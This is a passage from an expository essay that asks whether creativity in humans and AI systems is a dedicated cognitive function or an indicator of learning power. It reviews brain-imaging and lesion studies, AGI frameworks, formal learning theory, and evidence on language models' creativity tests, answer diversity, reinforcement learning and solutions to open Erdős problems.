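The best evidence for a dedicated system comes from Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease Onto a Common Brain Circuit*. They took the locations that were active during creative tasks in 36 imaging studies with 857 participants. As in Dietrich and Kanso's 2010 review, the locations were scattered across the brain. They then used scans of 1,000 other people to find what each location was connected to. In 86% of the studies, the locations belonged to a single circuit, made up of regions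 whose activity tends to fall when activity rises in the right frontal pole, just behind the forehead. Locations from studies of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, didn't fit this circuit as well. That makes the circuit more specific to creative tasks than the 2010 review would suggest, but it may also do other things. Kutsche and colleagues acknowledge that using working memory for comparison may hide what working memory and intelligence contribute to creativity.

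*Human brain networks encode creativity state* (2025) reports that recordings from inside the brain can distinguish creative thinking from mathematical reasoning. The result is weaker evidence for a dedicated creative system, since similar recordings could probably distinguish mathematics from remembering a holiday.

### Damage and stimulation

Brain damage can show whether a region is necessary for creativity, which imaging can't. Kutsche and colleagues compared their circuit with data on 56 patients with brain lesions. Damage to the side of the frontal lobe impaired performance on creative tasks the most. Patients with damage to the frontal pole were the least impaired, and on one task they did better than healthy people. Kutsche and colleagues tentatively suggest that the right frontal pole restrains creativity, perhaps by evaluating or censoring ideas. If so, the region is a poor candidate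 for a creative module, because losing such a module should make people less creative.

Some patients with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys tissue at the front and sides of the brain, develop a compulsion to make art. *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* discusses the theory that the damaged regions normally inhibit visual areas at the back of the brain, which become more active once that inhibition is gone. Colautti, Magenes and colleagues (2026), in *Creative thinking in Parkinson’s disease*, mention patients whose artistic drive increased after treatment with drugs that act on the dopamine system. The same kind of drug can also cause compulsive gambling, so it probably affects motivation in general rather than a separate creative drive, which one version of the function view proposes. Also, patients who paint more do not necessarily paint more originally.

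Brain damage can also affect parts of the creative process separately. *Two critical brain networks for generation and combination of remote associations* reports that patients' ability to generate remote associations depends on different frontal regions from their ability to combine them. This finding fits a creative process with several parts better than it fits a single creative component.

Surgeons can temporarily disrupt a brain region by passing a small current through it. In *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking*, patients took the alternative uses test while awake during brain tumour surgery. When the surgeons stimulated a point in the default mode network, the patients thought of fewer uses, but the uses were no less original.

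Bartoli, Devara and colleagues (2024), in *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking*, found the opposite. They stimulated the default mode network in nine epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The originality of the patients' ideas fell during stimulation and recovered afterwards, but the number and variety of ideas didn't change measurably. The stimulation also didn't affect what the patients reported when they let their minds wander.

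This is close to damage that impairs creativity alone, but the effect was small. A computer scored the originality of each use by how far its meaning was from the object's, and the median score fell from 0.97 to 0.94. The score didn't measure whether the uses would work. The patients also took no memory or reasoning tests during stimulation, so the stimulation may have disrupted those abilities too. This is a serious possibility because people also use the default mode network to remember their past and imagine their future.

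### Ordinary thinking and insight

The brain evidence agrees fairly well with what two psychologists had argued from the history of art and science. David Perkins, in *The Mind's Best Work* (1981), and Robert Weisberg, in *Creativity: Genius and Other Myths* (1986) and later books, held that creative work uses the same processes as everyday thinking. Their case has three main parts. Ordinary thinking already produces new things, such as sentences nobody has said before. Detailed records of famous discoveries and artworks show people extending earlier work in steps we can follow. If expertise, effort and familiar mental processes explain those steps, we have no reason to propose a special creative process.

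Weisberg's examples include the discovery of the structure of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick borrowed both the method of building physical models and the idea of looking for a helix from Linus Pauling's recent work on proteins. Weisberg also studied the *Guernica* sketches that Simonton and Gabora argued over. He pointed out that the first sketches already contain much of the final composition and that Picasso had used several of the figures in earlier works.

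Perkins emphasised noticing, remembering and recognising. He thought these abilities become creative when a person directs them towards making something new. For example, people can recognise a thing as something it isn't, as when they see a camel in a cloud.

Historical cases have a weakness as evidence, because almost any step looks reasonable once we know where it led. Many scientists knew Pauling's work but didn't find the structure of DNA. Weisberg can answer that Watson and Crick also had a particular combination of knowledge, colleagues and X-ray data. This is plausible but hard to test, because the discovery happened only once. Weisberg's argument is also stronger against the module claim than against the sequence claim, since ordinary processes might still need a special arrangement.

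Experiments on insight are the most direct challenge to the ordinary-thinking account. In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate every fifteen seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. The ratings rose steadily on algebra problems but stayed low on insight puzzles until just before the answer came. People could also predict fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but not which puzzles.

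Mark Jung-Beeman and colleagues (2004) looked for a difference in brain activity between problems solved with a sudden feeling of insight and problems solved without it. They gave people three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them ("apple"). Just before people solved a problem with insight, there was a burst of high-frequency activity over the right temporal lobe. The same people were solving the same kind of problem in both cases, so the difference was not simply due to the task.

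These results make it likely that people can reach an answer in more than one way, but they don't show that insight needs a separate process. In Hélie and Sun's model, confidence builds gradually, yet the answer still arrives suddenly. Weisberg and Joseph Alba had also tested the idea that insight means dropping a mistaken assumption. They used the nine-dot puzzle, in which people must draw four connected straight lines through all the dots in a square grid. This is possible only if the lines extend beyond the square. Most people still failed when Weisberg and Alba told them this, so dropping the assumption was evidently not enough.

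Insight is also different from creativity. Each word problem has one correct answer, which the experimenters already know. *The Aha! Glow* reports a correlation of 0.27 between the strength of people's insights on such problems and their creativity scores on the alternative uses test. The two are related, but someone can have strong insights without being especially creative.

### What carries over to machines

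Overall, the human evidence makes a dedicated creative component unlikely, though it can't rule one out. If people do create without such a component, designers can't argue that every creative machine must have one. But a machine with good memory, attention and reasoning won't necessarily be creative. Those abilities are already connected in people, and a designer might have to connect them in a machine.

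The reverse inference would be weaker still, because finding a creative module in the human brain would show only how one kind of mind is organised. People can hold just a few things in mind at once, and their brains have to run on very little energy. A machine with different limits might do better with another design. AlphaGo's designers divided its work between two networks, and they could have done so however the brain works.

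Test scores need similar care, because a correlation of 0.25 describes differences among people who all have much the same mental architecture, while machines can differ in the architecture itself. Researchers who give the alternative uses test to language models therefore have to establish from scratch what the scores measure.

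## Creativity as a measure of learning power

If people have no separate creative component, something else must explain why some of them find better new ideas than others. For machines, Thórisson and Helgasson's explanation is learning. Their reply to Duch, in the exchange that Duch and colleagues edited, is too short to spell out an argument, but it contains the parts of one:

1. A system that learns behaves in new ways, because it uses its growing knowledge to solve new problems or to solve old ones more efficiently.
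2. The more powerful its learning mechanisms are, the more sophisticated the new behaviour it can generate.
3. A system is more creative the newer and less obvious its solutions are.
4. Creativity therefore indicates learning power.

### From learning to creativity and back

Sophisticated behaviour can be obvious. After a month on soft sand, the exploration robot might have a gait finely adjusted to slope, moisture and load, but its designers could have predicted it. The argument therefore holds only if stronger learners find less obvious solutions, not just better-adjusted ones. This is plausible, because a robot that has learned more about rigid objects is more likely to see that its mast could be used as a lever. But a strong learner also discovers sooner which familiar method works best, and may then stop looking for others.

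A bigger problem is that the argument infers learning from new behaviour, though its premises are only that learning leads to new behaviour. New behaviour is good evidence of learning only if little else produces it. Suppose, for illustration, that strong learners find a non-obvious solution to 60% of hard problems and weak learners to 20%. Finding one then triples the odds that a system is a strong learner. If a very fast search lets weak learners do so for 50%, finding one raises the odds by only a fifth. Thórisson and Helgasson need a further premise, that little besides learning affects how creative a system is, and they neither state nor defend it.

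Thórisson and Helgasson could protect the conclusion by using "learning" broadly, and to some extent they do. In their reply to another commentator, Frank van der Velde, they count experience-based changes to a cognitive system's structure as learning. Suppose the robot reorganises itself so that one process proposes wild ideas and another filters them. Thórisson and Helgasson could call this learning, while Duch could say that the robot had acquired a creative function. All three would agree about what had happened and disagree only about whether designers must build in this arrangement or can leave the system to discover it.

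Thórisson and Helgasson advise against pursuing creativity for its own sake. Elsewhere in their response, they say they think a human-level system would be too complex for people to build by hand, so designers will have to leave much of its growth to the system itself. A handwritten creativity component would go against that approach. Their advice also makes sense if creativity is only an indicator of learning power, because adding creative behavior directly wouldn't make the system better at learning.

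But another of their arguments counts against the measure view. They warn against designing an AGI's functions first and adding realtime operation later, because the functions are so tightly coupled that adding it could be extremely difficult. If creativity depends on how an architecture's parts pass results to one another, designers who wait for it to emerge could find it just as hard to add later. A drive for novelty might also lead a system to more informative experiences, so pursuing something close to creativity could be useful even if the measure view is right.

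### What it means for creativity to emerge

Thórisson and Helgasson call creativity an "emergent surface phenomenon". "Emergent" often means only that parts together produce something none of them has alone. The temperature of a gas emerges in this sense from the motion of its molecules, and physicists can explain how. Some philosophers reserve the word for properties that even complete knowledge of the parts would not explain. The reply requires only the first sense. The second would undermine it, because if nothing about a system's learning explained its creativity, designers would have no reason to expect better learning to make it more creative.

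In *Emerging Ideas*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Fernandez (2025) proposes emergence as a third condition for creativity, alongside novelty and usefulness. On this account, a creative result depends on the rules that produced it but is distinct from them. Results appear creative to the extent that observers can't determine when the rules will produce them. Fernandez argues that creative programs can seem like borderline cases because a programmer who has specified the full procedure has already explained part of the result.

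Fernandez concludes that creativity is a property of reasoning in general rather than a separate phenomenon in the mind, a view close to Thórisson and Helgasson's. But if the appearance of creativity depends on what observers can't predict, it is a poor guide to learning power. The engineer who wrote the robot's software would find it less creative than a visitor would, although its learning power is the same in both cases.

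Even if creativity is emergent in the ordinary sense, it could still be a cognitive function. In the architecture AKIRA, attention emerges from spreading activation but counts as a cognitive function because it has its own role and mechanism. To exclude creativity, Thórisson and Helgasson would have to show that it has no role of its own, perhaps because finding non-obvious solutions is just part of solving problems. They concede in another reply that nobody knows the complete list of functions an AGI needs, so leaving creativity off the list is a matter of judgement.

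Creativity could be emergent without being a measure of learning power. Temperature emerges from the motion of molecules and is an excellent measure of their average energy. A cloud's shape also emerges from the motion of air and water, but it isn't a precise measure of any single property of that motion. Creativity could be more like the cloud's shape if it depends on learning, memory, available computation, goals and luck.

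### Creativity as problem solving

The idea that creativity needs no process of its own is much older than the 2012 exchange. In 1958, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, argued that creative thinking is a special kind of problem solving. They called problem solving creative to the extent that it met conditions such as a new and valuable product, unconventional thinking, great persistence, and a problem so vague at first that formulating it was part of the task. None of these conditions requires a mechanism that operates only in creative work.

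Newell, Shaw and Simon's own program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. One of its proofs was shorter than the one in the book. The program worked backwards from the theorem and used rules of thumb to avoid trying every possible proof. It could reuse theorems it had already proved, but it succeeded mainly because of the search method its programmers had designed. Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore support the claim that creativity is not a separate function, but their program poses a problem for the claim that creativity indicates learning power.

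### Creativity within general intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter list creativity, along with learning, knowledge, language and abstract reasoning, as a possible ingredient of intelligence. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and leave the individual ingredients undefined, treating creativity as one of many aspects of achieving goals. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter presentation of the same idea, explains that the range matters because an agent has to learn and adapt to cope with many situations nobody fully anticipated.

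The formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward on offer is bounded. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count for more, so one that needs ten extra bits has about a thousandth of the weight.

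Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for creativity. If an agent needs a non-obvious solution to earn a reward, only the reward counts toward its score. Two agents that earn the same rewards get the same score, even if one invented its methods and the other had them from the start. The approach thus treats creativity as a means of earning rewards, but provides no way to infer an agent's learning power from its creativity.

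The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter. It assigns a weight to every computable environment consistent with its experience, giving simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No part of AIXI is dedicated to creativity, yet it would find a non-obvious solution whenever that solution had the highest expected reward. A dedicated function is therefore unnecessary in principle, but AIXI needs unlimited computation. An agent with limited time and memory might need a dedicated way to find promising ideas among more candidates than it can check. Thórisson and Helgasson can't easily dismiss this possibility, because they consider limits on time and resources an integral part of intelligence.

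Legg also co-authored the Google DeepMind framework, in which Burnell and colleagues leave out creativity partly because novelty and quality may be general features of intelligent behaviour. Two of their ten faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are explicitly composite, so they don't exclude creativity merely because it combines other abilities. Problem solving includes "knowledge discovery", which covers new hypotheses, experiments and solutions in science. The framework therefore already includes much of what the strong sense of creativity describes, under problem solving.

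Burnell and colleagues' framework has separate entries for learning and problem solving, so a system could do well on one and badly on the other. If creative solutions belong under problem solving, they would indicate how well the system solves problems, and only indirectly how well it learns. The framework's detailed taxonomy also covers the ingredients of creativity less completely than its discussion of creativity suggests. In that discussion, Burnell and colleagues describe cognitive flexibility as both switching between ways of thinking and generating many distinct ideas, but the taxonomy entry includes only the switching.

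*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) also divides general intelligence into ten parts, none of which is creativity. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of ability tests. It places tasks that resemble Guilford's tests of divergent thinking under *long-term memory retrieval*. These tasks include producing many ideas about a topic, thinking of several solutions to a practical problem, and drawing as many things as possible in a short time. Their definitions mention speed, ease and number, but not originality.

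This classification separates producing ideas from learning. The ability to keep acquiring new information belongs to a different domain, *long-term memory storage*. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 language model, zero out of ten for storage and four out of ten for retrieval, which also includes accuracy. A system like this learned a great deal during training but retains little from later experience. Its creative ideas might therefore reflect the power of the training process rather than any present ability to learn. Thórisson and Helgasson's robot has to learn after it arrives, so an indicator of past training would not be enough for their purposes.

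### A formal link between learning and transformation

Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, connect learning with creativity mathematically. They use formal learning theory, the study of what a learner could work out in principle with unlimited time and data. In their example, a customer wants to teach a record-shop assistant what "grey music" is. She can't define it, so she names grey songs one after another and, over an infinite time, names them all. The assistant revises his idea of the genre as she goes. He succeeds if his idea eventually becomes exactly right and never changes again, although he can never know when this has happened.

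Let $\sigma$ be the sequence of examples so far and $M(\sigma)$ the learner's current hypothesis, a program that recognises members of the set. Espírito Santo and his colleagues treat the hypothesis as the rules of a conceptual space, in Boden's sense. They call an example $a$ *novel* if it is not already in $\sigma$, and *transformative* if adding it changes the hypothesis:

$$M(\sigma) \neq M(\sigma \diamond a),$$

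where $\sigma \diamond a$ is the old sequence with $a$ at the end. Transformational creativity then occurs whenever a learner changes its hypothesis as its experience grows.

As an illustration, three imaginary learners try to identify the set of positive even numbers from the examples 12, 8, 16, 8 again and 6. The careful learner finds the largest number that divides every example so far and guesses all its multiples. The stubborn learner always guesses "even numbers". The restless learner counts the examples so far and guesses the multiples of that count.

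| Example | Careful learner | Stubborn learner | Restless learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | multiples of 12 | even numbers | all whole numbers |
| 8 | multiples of 4 | even numbers | even numbers |
| 16 | multiples of 4 | even numbers | multiples of 3 |
| 8 | multiples of 4 | even numbers | multiples of 4 |
| 6 | even numbers | even numbers | multiples of 5 |
| Changes after the first example | 2 | 0 | 4 |

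Novelty is neither sufficient nor necessary for transformation. The number 16 is novel but doesn't change the careful learner's hypothesis, while the second 8 changes the restless learner's hypothesis without being novel. Espírito Santo and colleagues prove both results with learners much like the stubborn and restless ones. They also prove that novelty is necessary for any learner, such as the careful one, that responds only to which examples it has seen and not to their order or repetition.

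In this model, learning and transformation are closely linked, but more transformation doesn't mean better learning. Counting transformations would rank the restless learner first, although it never settles on an answer and gives up the right one after a single step. The stubborn learner is right throughout only because its answer happens to fit. The careful learner is the only one that learns, and it succeeds only if its transformations stop. Any learner that succeeds on an infinite set must eventually meet new examples without changing its answer.

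Part of the link is true by definition, since transformation in the model means a change of hypothesis in response to data. The definition applies to examples the learner receives, not to things it makes, and it does not require anything to be valuable. The authors present these results as preliminary and hope to study learners with separate rules for generating and evaluating artefacts.

They also point out that learning can happen before exploration as well as during it. An artist who has already learned a new style may only be exploring it in the studio, whereas one who develops the style while painting is transforming it. The start of exploration is partly a matter of choice, so the same work can count as either exploration or transformation. An evaluator using transformation as a measure would first have to fix a starting point.

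### What a good measure requires

Creativity is a good measure of learning power only if it rises with learning power, varies little for other reasons, and is not linked to learning power by definition. Creativity in the weak sense fails the second condition if a random generator counts as creative, and the third if the definition requires learning in order to exclude the generator. The strong sense does better because its definition, "new, effective and non-obvious", doesn't mention learning, so researchers can test whether the two are correlated.

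Other influences on creativity are harder to exclude. Chutaux (2026), in *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, also considers creativity emergent but doesn't connect it with learning alone. The proposed formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$C = \alpha W + \beta P + \gamma Z + \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the system's worldview, including its values, $P$ is the patterns it has learned, $Z$ is the cultural setting of its training data, and $\varepsilon$ is chance. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have no estimated values, and Chutaux says that the formula is not a creativity score. Nor does simply adding the terms seem right, since a lucky accident is worth more to a system that knows how to use it. But if even the general idea is correct, two systems that have learned the same patterns can differ in creativity because of their values, their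 setting or their luck.

An evaluator could keep the learned patterns, the setting and the computation fixed, and average over many problems to reduce the effect of luck. But creativity is unusually difficult to test repeatedly. Legg and Hutter list repeatability among the properties of a good intelligence test, meaning that someone who takes it again soon afterwards should get about the same score. A robot that has freed a wheel with its mast can't be creative in the same way the next time, and the better it learns, the more the first test changes its performance on the second. The evaluator would need a supply of fresh problems and would have to show that they were equally difficult.

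### Two robots with equal learning power

Suppose two exploration robots run identical learning software and start with the same knowledge. They differ in one setting, which determines how willing they are to try an untested idea when a familiar method is available. Each robot faces 100 different difficulties. For each, it can choose between its usual method, which has an 80% chance of working, and an unfamiliar, non-obvious one, which has a 60% chance. Both robots think of both methods and estimate the chances correctly.

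The cautious robot always uses the familiar method and solves about 80 of the problems, none of them creatively. The exploratory robot tries the unfamiliar method a quarter of the time and solves about 75 problems, about 15 of them in non-obvious ways. An evaluator who counted creative solutions would conclude that the exploratory robot was a far more powerful learner, although the two differ only in their attitude to risk.

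A defender of the measure view could reply that the evaluator should test what a robot can do, rather than what it tends to do. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's capabilities from its *propensities*, such as its willingness to take risks and its usual ways of solving problems. If the evaluator asked both robots for the least obvious method likely to work, they would give the same answers. Results from human tests are consistent with this reply, since the correlation between divergent thinking and intelligence tends to be higher when researchers tell people to be creative.

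This solution works only for a system that understands the request. Legg and Hutter note that evaluators can't assume a machine understands language well enough to follow commands, and suggest guiding it with rewards, as trainers do with animals. They admit that testing with rewards doesn't separate solving the task from discovering what the task is. The cautious robot might take a long time to discover that the evaluator was rewarding unusual methods, because it would seldom try one.

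The two robots might not stay equal either. After 100 problems, the exploratory robot has seen the results of about 25 unfamiliar methods, while the cautious robot has seen none. If the evaluator tests them again, the exploratory robot may find more non-obvious solutions even when both try their best. It has learned more because its experiences were different, though its learning software is no better.

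The defender might then count choosing informative experiences as part of learning power, which would make the exploratory robot the better learner from the start. But more exploration is not always better. Near the edge of a cliff, an untested movement could destroy the robot and end its learning. A powerful learner would explore less in dangerous places, where it might look less creative than a reckless robot that learned badly.

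## Whether creativity rises with capability in AI systems

If creativity indicates learning power, systems that have learned more should generally be more creative. We can check this with language models, because developers have released a long series of increasingly capable ones. The answer depends on whether we measure creativity by scores on the tests psychologists give people, variety across many answers, or solutions to problems that nobody had solved before.

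Capability is only a rough measure of learning power, because a model may also do well thanks to better training data or more time to work on each problem.

### Scores on creativity tests

Early results fitted the prediction that creativity rises with capability. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) used the divergent association task, in which participants list words as different in meaning as possible and are scored on the average distance between them. GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo scored only above the human average.

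The trend did not continue. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models in February and March 2025. They gave each model the word task 100 times and compared its scores with those of 8,907 people. They also gave the models the alternative uses test and compared their scores with those of 151 people. This table shows the average percentile of six of the models, where 50 matches the average person.

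| Model | Word association | Alternative uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 70 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 23 | 72 |

GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored below the average person on the word task, although GPT-4 had averaged about the 83rd percentile in a 2023 study by David Cropley. On the alternative uses task, every model scored above the average person. The originality score was 3.67 in 2025, compared with 3.22 for GPT-4 in 2023, but the comparison covered only five objects and the difference was not statistically significant. Haase and colleagues found no evidence of an increase over 18 to 24 months, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

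The models also rank differently on the two tests. Across all 14 models, the correlation between the rankings is about −0.5. With so few models this could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that both tests measure one underlying ability in machines. For example, o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason through problems step by step, came second on alternative uses and second to last on word association.

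Small changes in the wording of prompts had large effects. When the prompt named the word task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose from the 49th percentile to the 78th, while the DeepSeek model in the table did worse. Haase and colleagues suspect that the alternative uses test is so common in research that it appears often in training data. If so, a model could score well by recalling other people's answers.

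They also report that only 3 of 1,061 responses, or 0.28%, reached the top tenth of human scores on alternative uses. But the scores probably describe whole lists, because each model contributed exactly 56 or 112 of them even though the researchers had asked for 100 uses at a time. A long list seldom has an extreme average, even if it contains a few excellent ideas. In 2026, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues published a much larger study that compared language models with 100,000 people on the word task. Some models beat the average person, but the more creative half of people had a higher average than any model.

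The newest models Haase and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and developers have released far more capable ones since. Even if these newer models score higher, the wording effects and conflicting rankings would make it hard to attribute the improvement to creativity.

### Variety across many answers

A model can score well on a single answer and still give much the same answer every time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for this with 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots. They collected 50 answers per request from each of 25 models and used another model to turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, which gives a similarity close to 1.

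When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba produced an identical motto for a social media page. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

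Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 seems high only because Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so some convergence remains, but much less than first appeared.

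They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and measured variety by the *effective number* of comparisons,

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of comparison $i$. Two equally common comparisons give $N = 2$, and one that never varies gives $N = 1$. The 750 answers had an effective number of 6.2, but mainly because some models offered a menu of several metaphors. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor it was 1.86, and 85% of them used the river.

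Nobody knows whether people would do better. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The lack of variety also partly reflects the models' default behavior, which a prompt can change. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%. The answers were spread more evenly across ideas, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

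Neither study tests whether variety rises with capability. Peter West and Christopher Potts tested this in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), using tasks that reward unpredictable answers, such as generating random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and writing original poems. Models that did better on standard benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks. If variety is a fair sign of creativity, this is the opposite of what the measure view predicts.

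### How post-training narrows the answers

The most likely cause is *post-training*. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then adjust it in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared this kind of training with training models to imitate good examples. Models trained on human preferences handled unfamiliar requests better, which by the usual standard means they had learned more, but their answers varied much less.

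A standard result explains how this can happen. If training rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving far from the base model, the ideal outcome is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 40% of its answers, and raters like that metaphor very slightly more than any other, by 0.2 points. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the river by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its share rises from 40% to 83%. The raters need not dislike the other metaphors at all.

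Models may still be able to produce unusual answers after post-training. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues found that human raters do prefer familiar text, and proposed asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities. In creative writing this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, with larger gains for more capable models. A defender of the measure view can argue that if the exploratory and cautious robots described earlier differed only in what they tended to do, post-training may likewise have changed a model's tendencies without changing its abilities.

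### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

A similar dispute concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model attempts mathematics or programming problems and a program rewards correct answers. This training greatly improves models on such problems. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether it helps them find solutions they could not find before, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

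They let each model try every problem many times and counted the problems it solved at least once. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. Before training, a model solves the first problem on 30% of attempts and the second, which needs an unusual method, on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never tries the unusual method.

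| | Average success, 1 attempt | Average success, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The trained models' correct solutions were generally ones the base models were already reasonably likely to produce. On this evidence, the training made models more reliable and somewhat narrower, but not more inventive.

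Two replies followed within months. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, especially when the answer is a small whole number. When they counted only solutions with correct reasoning, the trained models still outperformed the base models. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had.

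So Yue's result seems to describe particular training runs, not a limit on the method. A solution that a base model would find once in ten million attempts is also practically out of its reach. If training raises the chance to one in ten, an engineer will regard that as a discovery, although the trained model's solution would score lower on Simonton's formula because the model was more likely to produce it.

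### Solutions to open problems

Open problems are a better test of creativity in the strong sense because there is no existing answer to copy. Researchers must first confirm that a problem is open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, had missed.

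Less than a year later, Bloom helped build a test from problems that he was confident nobody had solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the test, a set of 68 problems that he chose from 652 open ones for their difficulty and importance. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

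OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, so the test can't rank those four. When Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, it solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, so its success was probably not luck in a single run. A model might also find a good argument but fail to write it in Lean. The Lean version of one earlier AI proof ran to 1.2 million lines, compared with 18 pages in ordinary language.

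Astra solved three more problems with larger budgets and repeated attempts, but all its attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. It had no further training between the two, so the extra solutions came from more computation, more attempts or changes in how Epoch AI set up the agent. The number of problems solved therefore depends on the effort put into solving them as well as on what the system has learned. The fixed $300 budget controls for part of this, though it buys different amounts of work from models with different prices.

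A correct solution can still be unoriginal. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only routine techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method. They expect most solutions to the paper's 68 problems to contain important new ideas, but experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

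Experts have reached different verdicts on individual results. According to Quanta Magazine, one AI solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all made by an internal version of Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

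OpenAI made its largest release on 6 October 2026, publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Counting each of the 372 problems as one success gives a rate of about 9%, but the true rate depends on how many correct results OpenAI left out and how hard the problems were.

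OpenAI withdrew three of the model's manuscripts less than 24 hours after their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to turn out to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that no computer has checked.

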